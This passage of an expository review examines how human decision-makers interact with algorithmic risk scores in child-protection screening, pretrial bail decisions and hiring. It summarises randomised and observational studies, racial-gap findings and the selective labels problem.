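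All this may depend on the screeners' experience. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would learn to do the same. A recruit who has always had a score might check the records less carefully, which would make automation bias more likely.

### Two findings about race

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened to this imbalance if the tool's scores alone had determined which children were investigated. They used the corrected scores and assumed that all children scoring 15 or more, and no others, would be investigated.

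| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (simulated) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Screeners with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The screeners disagreed with the tool in both directions. Among all Black children, they declined to investigate 22.3% whom the tool would have flagged and investigated 13.1% whom it would not have flagged, so their investigation rate was 9.2 points lower than the tool's flag rate. Among white children, the shares were 17.6% and 19.5%, so the investigation rate was 1.9 points higher. The paper prints the last share as 29.5%, which does not fit its own totals. Together, these differences narrowed the gap between Black and white children by 11 points.

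The tool has one of its widest racial gaps at a cut-off of 15, but the screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off the researchers tried. In some courts, by contrast, judges' overrides have widened racial gaps.

The screeners said the tool overstates the risk for families with long public records. The county's data records families' use of public services but not therapy they pay for privately. Because Black families have more contact with public agencies on average, correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if a screener never thought about race. Five caseworkers said they also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. These explanations are plausible but uncertain, because the researchers interviewed the screeners three years after the decisions and showed them statistics about the gap before asking about it.

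Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 on which screeners could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with similar allegations, families and risk scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

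The two findings are compatible because the researchers compared screeners who had the tool with different things: Cheng and colleagues with the tool on its own, and Rittenhouse and colleagues with screeners who did not have it. The table above is consistent with both findings, since the screeners' gap was smallest when they had the tool.

A tool with a gap of 20 points can still narrow the screeners' gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose a county receives 100 referrals about Black families and 100 about white families, and that 50 of the Black families and 30 of the white families have high scores. If the county investigated every high-scoring family and no others, the gap would be 20 points. Without the tool, screeners investigate 70% of the high-scoring Black families, 50% of the high-scoring white families and 40% of everyone else. That makes 55 Black families and 43 white families,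 a gap of 12 points. The county then introduces a default that raises the investigation rate for high-scoring families to 80% in both groups. Screeners now investigate 60 Black families and 52 white families, a gap of 8 points. The gap narrows because the default removes the unequal treatment of high-scoring families. It stays well below the tool's gap because screeners still leave out some high-scoring families and investigate 40% of the others.

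Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny. The gap narrowed most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell 65%, from 9.2 points to 3.2. For most of these referrals, screeners need approval not to investigate.

The overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool but then partly returned, although the change among the highest scores lasted. Attributing these changes to the tool requires assuming that nothing else affected the gap. Cheng and colleagues found a similar fall, from 11.3 to 9 points, but were reluctant to credit the tool because the county had changed other policies in the same period. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, as their paper discloses.

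Screeners could narrow the gap in ways that harm children, by ignoring Black children in danger or investigating white families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for signs of this. The share of referrals that screeners dismissed but that were followed by foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families. The share that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell by 18% in both groups. These declines are encouraging, but the agency itself confirms allegations and seeks removals, so neither measure is independent of its judgement.

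### The ACLU's criticism and the county's answer

Even if the tool has narrowed the gap, its design may be unfair to some families. The ACLU examined the model's weights and about 800 variables from the county's records and made three main criticisms.

The screening policy uses one score for a whole household. In the audit's hypothetical example, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The hotline report is about the youngest, but the whole family is labeled high risk because of the eldest's score. The policy labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk.

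Taking the highest score also makes large families look riskier. By design, about 15% of cases score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of at least one such score. Siblings share most of their family's history, so the true chance is lower, but it is still more than 15% unless their scores are identical.

A household score is defensible because an investigator visits the home, not just one child. Even before the tool existed, the county required staff to assess every child on a referral. But a tool can give a household score without hiding the individual scores. A similar tool in Colorado shows every child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

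The ACLU's second criticism is that the tool relies on records from the criminal justice and mental-health systems, which have long treated some communities worse than others. The third is that some inputs are past events that a family can never change. A parent who has recovered from an addiction may still have a higher score because of the addiction.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* sets out the county's general position but does not mention the audit. The county argues that critics should compare the tool with the alternatives. It had no structured risk assessment before 2016, and research has found that racial gaps narrowed after the county began using the tool. The county also says that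 screeners treat the score as extra information, not as a replacement for their judgement.

This answers the claim that the tool made racial gaps worse, but not the ACLU's objections to its design. The county compares the tool with having no tool, while the ACLU compares it with tools the county could have built instead. A score that narrows the average gap can still be unfair to a recovered parent, and a different version might narrow the gap just as much without that unfairness.

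### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies can show whether the tool made children safer, because no one randomised which families it scored. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and choose about 30%. The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. The team could see the children's scores for households in one group, and discussed the other households as usual with no score on the screen. Households reported again stayed in their original group.

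The model predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years, mostly from the family's history with child-protection agencies, and did not use the current allegation. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of foster care, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. Teams were free to ignore the score, and there was no default for high scores. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where it was available.

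The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. Unlike a foster care placement, a hospital visit does not depend on an agency decision. The researchers combined six kinds of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | Average set to 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
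| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment, per child | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The fall in injuries matters most to a parent or a policymaker, but its size is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to one of about 39%, and a 95% interval would include no change. The 60% fall in extreme harm has a much smaller p-value, but the researchers had not planned that test. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. The estimated effect for all six was a reduction in harm, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall result.

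The total number of hospital visits was about the same in both groups, as was the number of less urgent visits, so families had not stopped going to hospital. Neither repeat reports nor foster care changed significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in foster care.

The evidence on race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the difference almost disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers added hospital records of race. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all appeared to shrink by more than half, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

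### How the score may have helped

The overall number of investigations stayed the same, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before, so more investigations of these children can't explain the result.

But the teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, and on 6% when it did not. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although this result is only weakly significant. The agency investigated neither group, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe.

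Grimon and Mills propose that the score freed the teams' attention. Before a team can judge a new allegation, someone has to look through years of records and work out what they mean. With a score that summarizes this history, the team has more time to consider what the score omits, such as who has custody now and whether the situation has changed.

The teams' notes offer some support. With the score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention custody or the other children in the family (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time (p = 0.039). However, the words about time include "prior", "past" and "history" as well as "new" and "current", so the increase could mean that the score led teams to talk more about the family's record, which the score already covers.

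The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes expressed uncertainty, and hardly at all otherwise. The pattern was the same when comparing discussions of at least 15 minutes with shorter ones. This could mean that the score saves effort where effort is scarce, or that teams in doubt pay more attention to any new information. The researchers also acknowledge that seeing any number may have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A trial that showed some teams a plain summary of the records, without a score, could test this.

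### Level of risk and benefit from investigating

There is another reason why a good team might not investigate the highest scores first. A child's level of risk is the chance of harm if nobody visits. The benefit of investigating is how much a visit would reduce that chance:

benefit = risk without an investigation − risk with an investigation

Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, but a social worker already visits the family every week, and another investigation would lower the risk only to 38%. A second child has a 15% risk, and an investigation would lower it to 5% because no one has yet noticed that the mother's new partner is violent. A model that ranks children by risk would rank the first child higher. An agency with time for only one investigation should choose the second child, because investigating that case would prevent five times as much expected harm.

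Like the first child, many high-scoring children in Colorado already had an open case, and 30% of those with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. For the same reason, the Allegheny caseworker saw no point in investigating the family of the boy in custody.

Grimon and Mills think that the teams may have been considering benefit as well as risk. Their results fit this idea but don't establish it. The children whom teams chose when they had the score had more injuries and more earlier hospital visits, which are signs of high risk that the score had missed, so the teams may simply have become better at judging risk from facts outside the score. To measure benefit directly, researchers would have to investigate some families at random and compare their outcomes with those of similar families. That would be hard to justify when a child may be in danger.

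A screening tool trained on past cases can learn which children entered foster care, but those outcomes alone are not enough to identify which children an investigation would have protected. Each family either had an investigation or did not, so the records never show what would have happened to the same child in the other case.

### A simulated comparison with the algorithm alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires an investigation of some allegations and forbids one for others, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead simulated an algorithm that selects the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They started with the children whose teams had no score and grouped them by the team's decision and the algorithm's simulated decision.

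| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred, assuming that the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

Where the team and the algorithm agree, the outcome is known. The assumption in the top right cell, that every investigation the algorithm would have skipped was useless, favours the algorithm. For the bottom left cell, where only the algorithm would have investigated, the researchers tried a range of benefits from investigating, but never let a child's harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

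Teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm as long as an investigation lowered harm by less than one standard deviation. This limit is generous because children who entered foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. The difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant, so the simulation does not prove that the teams were better, but it also gives no reason to prefer the algorithm. The algorithm would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams, with no sign that this would have made those children safer.

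A county could instead require investigations only for the very highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. In Colorado, this milder policy might have helped teams that could not see the score. Among children with a score of 20 whom those teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, it was only 0.1 above average, so a default would have had much less harm to prevent. This comparison is also imprecise (p = 0.07).

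Rittenhouse and colleagues are more favourable to defaults, crediting Allegheny's with much of the narrowing in racial gaps and with catching dangerous cases that screeners used to miss. But they identify those cases by whether a child later entered foster care, which is what the tool predicts, so a policy of investigating high scores is likely to look good by that measure. Investigations that did not lead to foster care also became more common among the highest scores. Some may have helped the family enough to keep the child at home, and others may have been unnecessary. Hospital records like Colorado's could help Allegheny find out which was more common.

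## Bail decisions and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the defendant outright, set conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail or order detention. These decisions take only minutes, but they can do lasting harm. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man facing drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and those in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

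Unlike the screeners and the tool in child protection, bail judges and risk scores predict much the same thing, which is whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Either event counts as pretrial misconduct. Even with this shared target, it is hard for a court to check whose predictions are better, because it never finds out what jailed defendants would have done if released.

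### The defendants nobody released

This is the selective labels problem. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 low-scoring defendants, and the court randomly assigns half to a strict judge and half to a lenient one.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 300 | 400 |
| Committed misconduct after release | 30 (10%) | 48 (12%) |

Of the 700 people the judges released, 78 (about 11%) committed misconduct. The algorithm would also have released the other 300, so its misconduct rate would have been between 7.8%, if none of them had committed misconduct, and 37.8%, if all of them had. The court's records alone cannot narrow this range.

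Random assignment helps because the two groups of 500 should be about equally risky. When the release rate rose from 60% to 80%, the misconduct rate among released defendants rose by two percentage points. If that trend continues in a straight line, releasing everyone would produce a misconduct rate of 14%, which is the figure to use when evaluating the algorithm. At that rate, about 62 of the 300 people in jail, or 21%, would have committed misconduct if released, so judging the algorithm only by released defendants would have made it look too good.

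The straight line is an assumption, but it matters less when some judges release nearly everyone. If a judge had released 495 of her 500 defendants, the outcomes of those 495 would have given the answer almost directly.

### Comparing 62 judges with an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used this idea to study overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their 2023 working paper gives the details, and the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same main result. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

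The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They worked from a written report that listed the algorithm's inputs and some information the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's race and address, details of the charge, and any warnings from court staff. The court ran day and night with a rotating group of judges, so among people arrested at similar times, chance largely determined which judge each person got.

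The researchers compared the judges with the algorithm in four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, find the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everyone up to that score, as the algorithm would with that threshold.
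3. Repeat this for other thresholds, to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70% to 100%.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, allowing for chance.

The last step separates disagreements about whom to release from disagreements about how many to release. If a judge releases more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks defendants in the same order, the two will have the same misconduct rate once the algorithm's release rate is set to match hers, so her overrides won't count for or against her.

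On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (95% confidence interval roughly 78% to 100%). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random (95% confidence interval roughly 42% to 97%).

Without the random assignment, the study could have shown almost nothing about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Under the best and worst possible assumptions about the defendants in jail, the share ranged from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge, and made those assumptions only about the few remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

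There is little sign that the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants they released, but the estimated rate if everyone had been released was only 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, those they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. If so, releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, though the number of offences would still have risen. The 9% estimate has a margin of error of more than ten points either way, so the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier than those released.

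The figures measure the combined effect of a judge's overrides, so many individual overrides may still have been right. Suppose a judge jails ten people whom the algorithm would release, and releases ten whom it would jail. Two of the first ten would have committed misconduct if released, and four of the second ten do. She was right to jail two people and to release six, but her overrides still added a net two cases of misconduct.

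### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for anyone to identify the best ones with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore put judges with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm in a "low-skill" group and the rest in a "high-skill" group. This is a generous definition of high skill, since a judge with an 85% chance of being worse than the algorithm would qualify. Still, the high-skill judges as a group did better than the algorithm.

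| | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm's | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Variation in release decisions explained by the algorithm's inputs | 21% | 20% |
| Change in release rate after a shocking, unrelated case | +0.2 points | −5.6 points |

The difference between the groups seems to be more than luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. They found that a judge whose expected misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

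Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for people with similar scores and records. They differed more in how they used private information. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom court staff had warned about, although both facts predicted misconduct.

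Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, they became harsher towards other defendants over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed (last row of the table). Across all judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

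In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the low-skill group reported giving more weight to race when setting money bail, while the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The high-skill group's decisions also tended to be fairer. Among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have a smaller gap between their release rates for white and non-white defendants than the algorithm did.

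Judges' characteristics did little to predict their skill. Of the eight the researchers tested, including experience, party and how often the judge overrode the algorithm, only a career in the police was significantly associated with skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. With eight comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

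The high-skill judges may have been better at preventing misconduct as well as predicting it. They ordered drug and alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often than the low-skill judges, and supervision 13 points more often, while the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision work, some defendants did well because of what the judge ordered. A court could then copy those orders without giving judges more freedom to override the algorithm.

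An override is therefore weak evidence that a judge knows something useful. Judges could see that a telephone number was missing, which was information the algorithm did not have, but acting on it made their decisions worse. The emergency doctors' decisions did contain useful information that their risk score lacked, but this did not establish that their overrides were worthwhile.

### A model of the judge

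A risk score models a defendant's behavior. Researchers can use the same records to train a second model, which estimates from past decisions how likely judges are to release that defendant. Selective labels don't prevent this, because the records include a decision for every case, even when the outcome is missing.

Comparing the two models can show where judges weigh factors differently from the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, both groups of judges were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same risk score, so they were giving probation more weight than the algorithm did. The judges may have been right, because the algorithm was a simple points system that could have given probation too little weight. To find out, researchers have to check whether people on probation commit more misconduct than others with the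 same score.

A court could also use a model that predicts judges' decisions. It would release the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release until it reached the judges' usual release rate. This "predicted judge" follows the real judges' habits, but without their private information or the noise in their decisions.

Suppose 100 defendants have short records and a 10% risk of misconduct, and another 100 have long records and a 30% risk. A judge releases 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. If her choices within each group are no better than random, she can expect 8 + 18 = 26 cases of misconduct. The predicted judge ranks defendants by how likely the real judge is to release them, so it releases all 100 of the first group and 40 of the second. That is the same number of people, but the expected number of cases is only 10 + 12 = 22. The real judge can do better only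 if her private information helps her avoid more than four cases through her choice of whom to release within each group.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used bail records from New York City to compare judges with a model that predicted the judges' own decisions. The model did better than the judges, and Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than private information improved them. A second model, which predicted defendants' behaviour, did better still. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, summarises their result as showing that letting this second model decide could have cut the jail population by 42% without raising crime.

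Comparing judges with a model that predicts their decisions measures only the net effect of removing both noise and private information. Judges may have had valuable private information, but their inconsistency may have outweighed its benefit. If the model pools many judges' decisions, some of its advantage may also come from averaging out differences between judges, even if each judge is consistent.

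Angelova and colleagues built separate models to predict the decisions of high-skill and low-skill judges. The two models performed almost identically, which suggests that the groups had similar habits. High-skill judges did better than their model, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Low-skill judges trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points. Their predictable use of its inputs explained only about 0.7 points of that gap, and most of it came from decisions that departed from their habits. An average over all judges, like the one in New York, can therefore hide a minority whose departures are worth keeping.

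### What judges see in a face

Some apparent inconsistency in judges' decisions may be a consistent response to something missing from the data. If judges are harsher towards untidy defendants but the records do not mention tidiness, two people with identical records can get different decisions for no visible reason. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to find such factors without guessing them in advance.

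They began by training a neural network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant. Given only the pixels of the defendant's mugshot, the network accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. The mugshot explains a smaller share of the total variation, because much of what judges do is hard to predict from any data. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention about 20 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

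To test whether the network was just picking up something already known, Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for age, sex, race, skin colour and four impressions that psychologists have studied: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The mugshot remained about as predictive. They also paid people to look at mugshots and guess whom the judge would jail. These guesses were modestly better than chance, but the network's predictions contained much information that the guesses did not.

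To find out what that was, the researchers generated two synthetic versions of a mugshot, one with a much higher predicted chance of detention and one with a much lower chance, while changing as little else as possible. Comparing photographs of real people would have been less useful, because any two people differ in many ways that do not affect the prediction.

The researchers might have seen whatever they expected to see in these pairs, so they recruited people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk of detention, and told them after each guess whether they were right. Accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many named the same thing, which the researchers called being "well-groomed".

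A separate group of people rated real mugshots for grooming, and their ratings partly matched the network's predictions. The researchers then produced new pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. This time participants described one face as wider, rounder or puffier, which the researchers called "heavy-faced".

Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the most well-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced. These differences are large, given that judges detained about 23% of defendants overall. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

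### From an unexplained gap to a test

Before this study, someone who noticed that a judge had jailed just one of two defendants with the same risk score could only guess why. The judge might have had private information or been in a bad mood. The study suggests an explanation that researchers can test, which is that judges are harsher towards badly groomed defendants.

One test is whether grooming predicts misconduct among people with the same risk score, using the random assignment of judges to account for jailed defendants. If it does, judges may be responding to a real sign of risk; otherwise, they are probably making a mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that differences in risk could not explain the mugshot's predictive power.

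Photographs alone cannot show whether grooming itself changes the decision, because a badly groomed defendant may also be drunk, ill or poor. The researchers found no sign that grooming and heavy-facedness were merely stand-ins for drug use, mental health or poverty, but they could check only what the data recorded. They also ran an experiment in which participants acted as judges. Each participant saw a criminal record with a face that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants were more likely to jail defendants shown with the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced versions.

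That experiment shows these features can affect people's decisions, but judging from a short description and a photograph is very different from being a judge with a courtroom of defendants. A more convincing test would give a random half of defendants the chance to wash, shave and put on clean clothes before they see the judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan say establishing cause and effect is beyond the scope of their article.

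The names are also less precise than the network's predictions. "Heavy-faced" may combine several things, such as weight, age and expression, and judges may respond to only one of them. The procedure finds only patterns strong enough for a network to learn and simple enough for people to describe, so it would miss a judge's reaction to one unusual case.

### When agreement is a form of cover

Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that judges may agree with an algorithm's recommendation because doing so protects them from blame, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they share its assessment of the defendant.

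Kentucky's algorithm gave defendants up to 24 points, mostly for their criminal history. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Court staff told judges over the phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. It made no recommendation for people with high scores and did not change how staff calculated scores. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

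About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law, judges released only around a third of them without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 50%, with no similar rise among defendants with high scores.

The clearest evidence comes from defendants just above and just below the threshold. People with risk scores of 13 and 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation for release. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to defendants just below the threshold than to those just above it, partly because staff described the lower group as "moderate" instead of "high" risk. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2 percentage points. Judges had granted release without money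 bail to only about 16% of defendants just above the threshold, so this is a relative increase of almost 40%.

The true effect may be a little smaller, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She also looked at people with no risk factors who faced only minor charges. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points.

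Her explanation starts from the fact that only one kind of mistake is visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see it. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody ever knows. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of blame > chance that the defendant cannot pay × cost of jailing the defendant

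Suppose half of defendants cannot pay bail, and a judge gives a weight of 1 to jailing someone and a weight of 5 to being blamed for a crime by someone she released. She will set money bail when the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her threshold rises to 20%. She will then release a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although neither her estimate nor the algorithm's score has changed. As Albright told McKay, some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

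Albright did not measure blame, so other explanations are possible. Judges may have taken the law as a statement of what the state wanted, or may have followed recommendations to avoid having to explain an override. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose a more general model in which a recommendation becomes a default, and rejecting it has a downside for the decision-maker. Under all these explanations, judges can follow a recommendation more often without changing their minds about the defendant.

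Judges' behavior around elections provides some evidence that blame affects their bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following the recommendations more often does not seem to have made the judges' decisions more accurate.

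In Kentucky, the number of overrides depended on where the legislature set the threshold for its recommendation, so counting overrides doesn't by itself show how closely judges and the algorithm agree about risk. A court that wants to know what its judges think of a defendant could ask them to estimate the risk before showing them the recommendation.

### Aims that the score leaves out

No risk score includes a judge's aim of avoiding blame, and judges may also have better aims that the scores omit. A judge might release a mother so that her children can stay at home, or jail a violent husband whose overall risk of misconduct is low. If so, a higher misconduct rate may reflect the judge's other aims rather than poor predictions.

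Angelova and colleagues give a legal answer and several statistical ones. The law in the city they studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct and explicitly barred them from pursuing other goals. A judge who pursued another goal would therefore have failed at the task set by law, whatever the motive. The legal answer would not work for sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several goals.

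The researchers also tested whether judges' particular aims could explain the results. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct separately and with each offence weighted by its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also favour certain defendants, so the researchers divided the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges tended to do worse on both accuracy and racial fairness, so they were not giving up one for the other.

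These checks cover only the aims that the researchers thought of and could measure. None of the groups separates out parents, such as the mother with children at home, so the checks could miss a judge who favours parents at every age and for every charge.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows for a wider range of aims by checking whether any preferences of a given kind could justify a judge's decisions. Suppose a judge may be as harsh or lenient as she likes towards people of a particular race or people facing felony charges, but age may affect her decisions only through risk. Among defendants of the same race with the same kind of charge, 30% of the young people she releases miss their court dates. If she predicts accurately, she must accept a risk of at least 30% in some of these cases. But decisions by more lenient judges show that only 20% of the older people she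 jails would have missed court. She must therefore be jailing some older people who are less likely to miss court than some of the young people she releases.

Neither preferences about race or charges nor accurate private information can explain this, so the judge must be misjudging how age affects risk. The Jerusalem Post reports that the average judge made such systematic mistakes on 24% of defendants when the test allowed for preferences about both race and felony charges.

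The conclusion still depends on which factors the test allows judges to care about for their own sake. The judge in this example may know that young defendants miss court more often and release them anyway because she thinks jail would do them more harm. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the law lets her consider that harm.

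## Hiring and the weights recruiters and language models use

Bail researchers had to use past decisions and mugshots to infer what judges respond to. Hiring researchers can instead write fictional applications, change one detail at a time and record how the score changes. They can also give the same applications to a recruiter and a language model to see whether the two weigh the same facts differently.

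### How to measure weights

A recruiter has to predict how well an applicant will do the job from cues, such as years of experience and a test result, that are each only loosely related to future performance. The oldest framework for studying this kind of judgement is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. He pictured the cues as a lens between a quality that can't be observed directly and a person's judgement of it.

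Judgement analysis, the method that grew out of this idea, uses a recruiter's ratings of many applicants. A regression finds the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them:

rating = constant + *w*₁ × experience + *w*₂ × test result + … + remainder

Applying the same procedure to a model's scores gives the model's weights. The part that the weights don't explain contains noise and any response to facts that the regression leaves out.

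A standard result from this research shows why two judges with similar weights can still disagree often. The correlation between their ratings is

*r* = *G* × *R*₁ × *R*₂ + *C* × √(1 − *R*₁²) × √(1 − *R*₂²)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ measure how closely each judge's ratings follow that judge's own weighted sum, *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and *C* is the correlation between the remainders. Suppose a recruiter and a model have almost the same weights (*G* = 0.9) and unrelated remainders (*C* = 0). The model's ratings follow its weighted sum closely (0.95), but the recruiter's follow hers less closely (0.7). Their ratings correlate at 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.60. If her remainder is mostly noise, averaging her ratings with a colleague's would raise this correlation more than persuading her to change her weights.

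### Why real applications mislead

In real applications, strengths tend to occur together. Suppose a recruiter ignores which university an applicant attended but adds 10 points for a strong covering letter, and that 70% of applicants from famous universities write strong letters, compared with 40% of other applicants. If the researcher has no record of the letters, a regression will assign 10 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 3 points to attending a famous university, although the recruiter gives it no weight.

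Recording the letters helps, but it may not be enough. When two cues have a correlation of 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many ratings to measure their weights as precisely as if the cues were uncorrelated.

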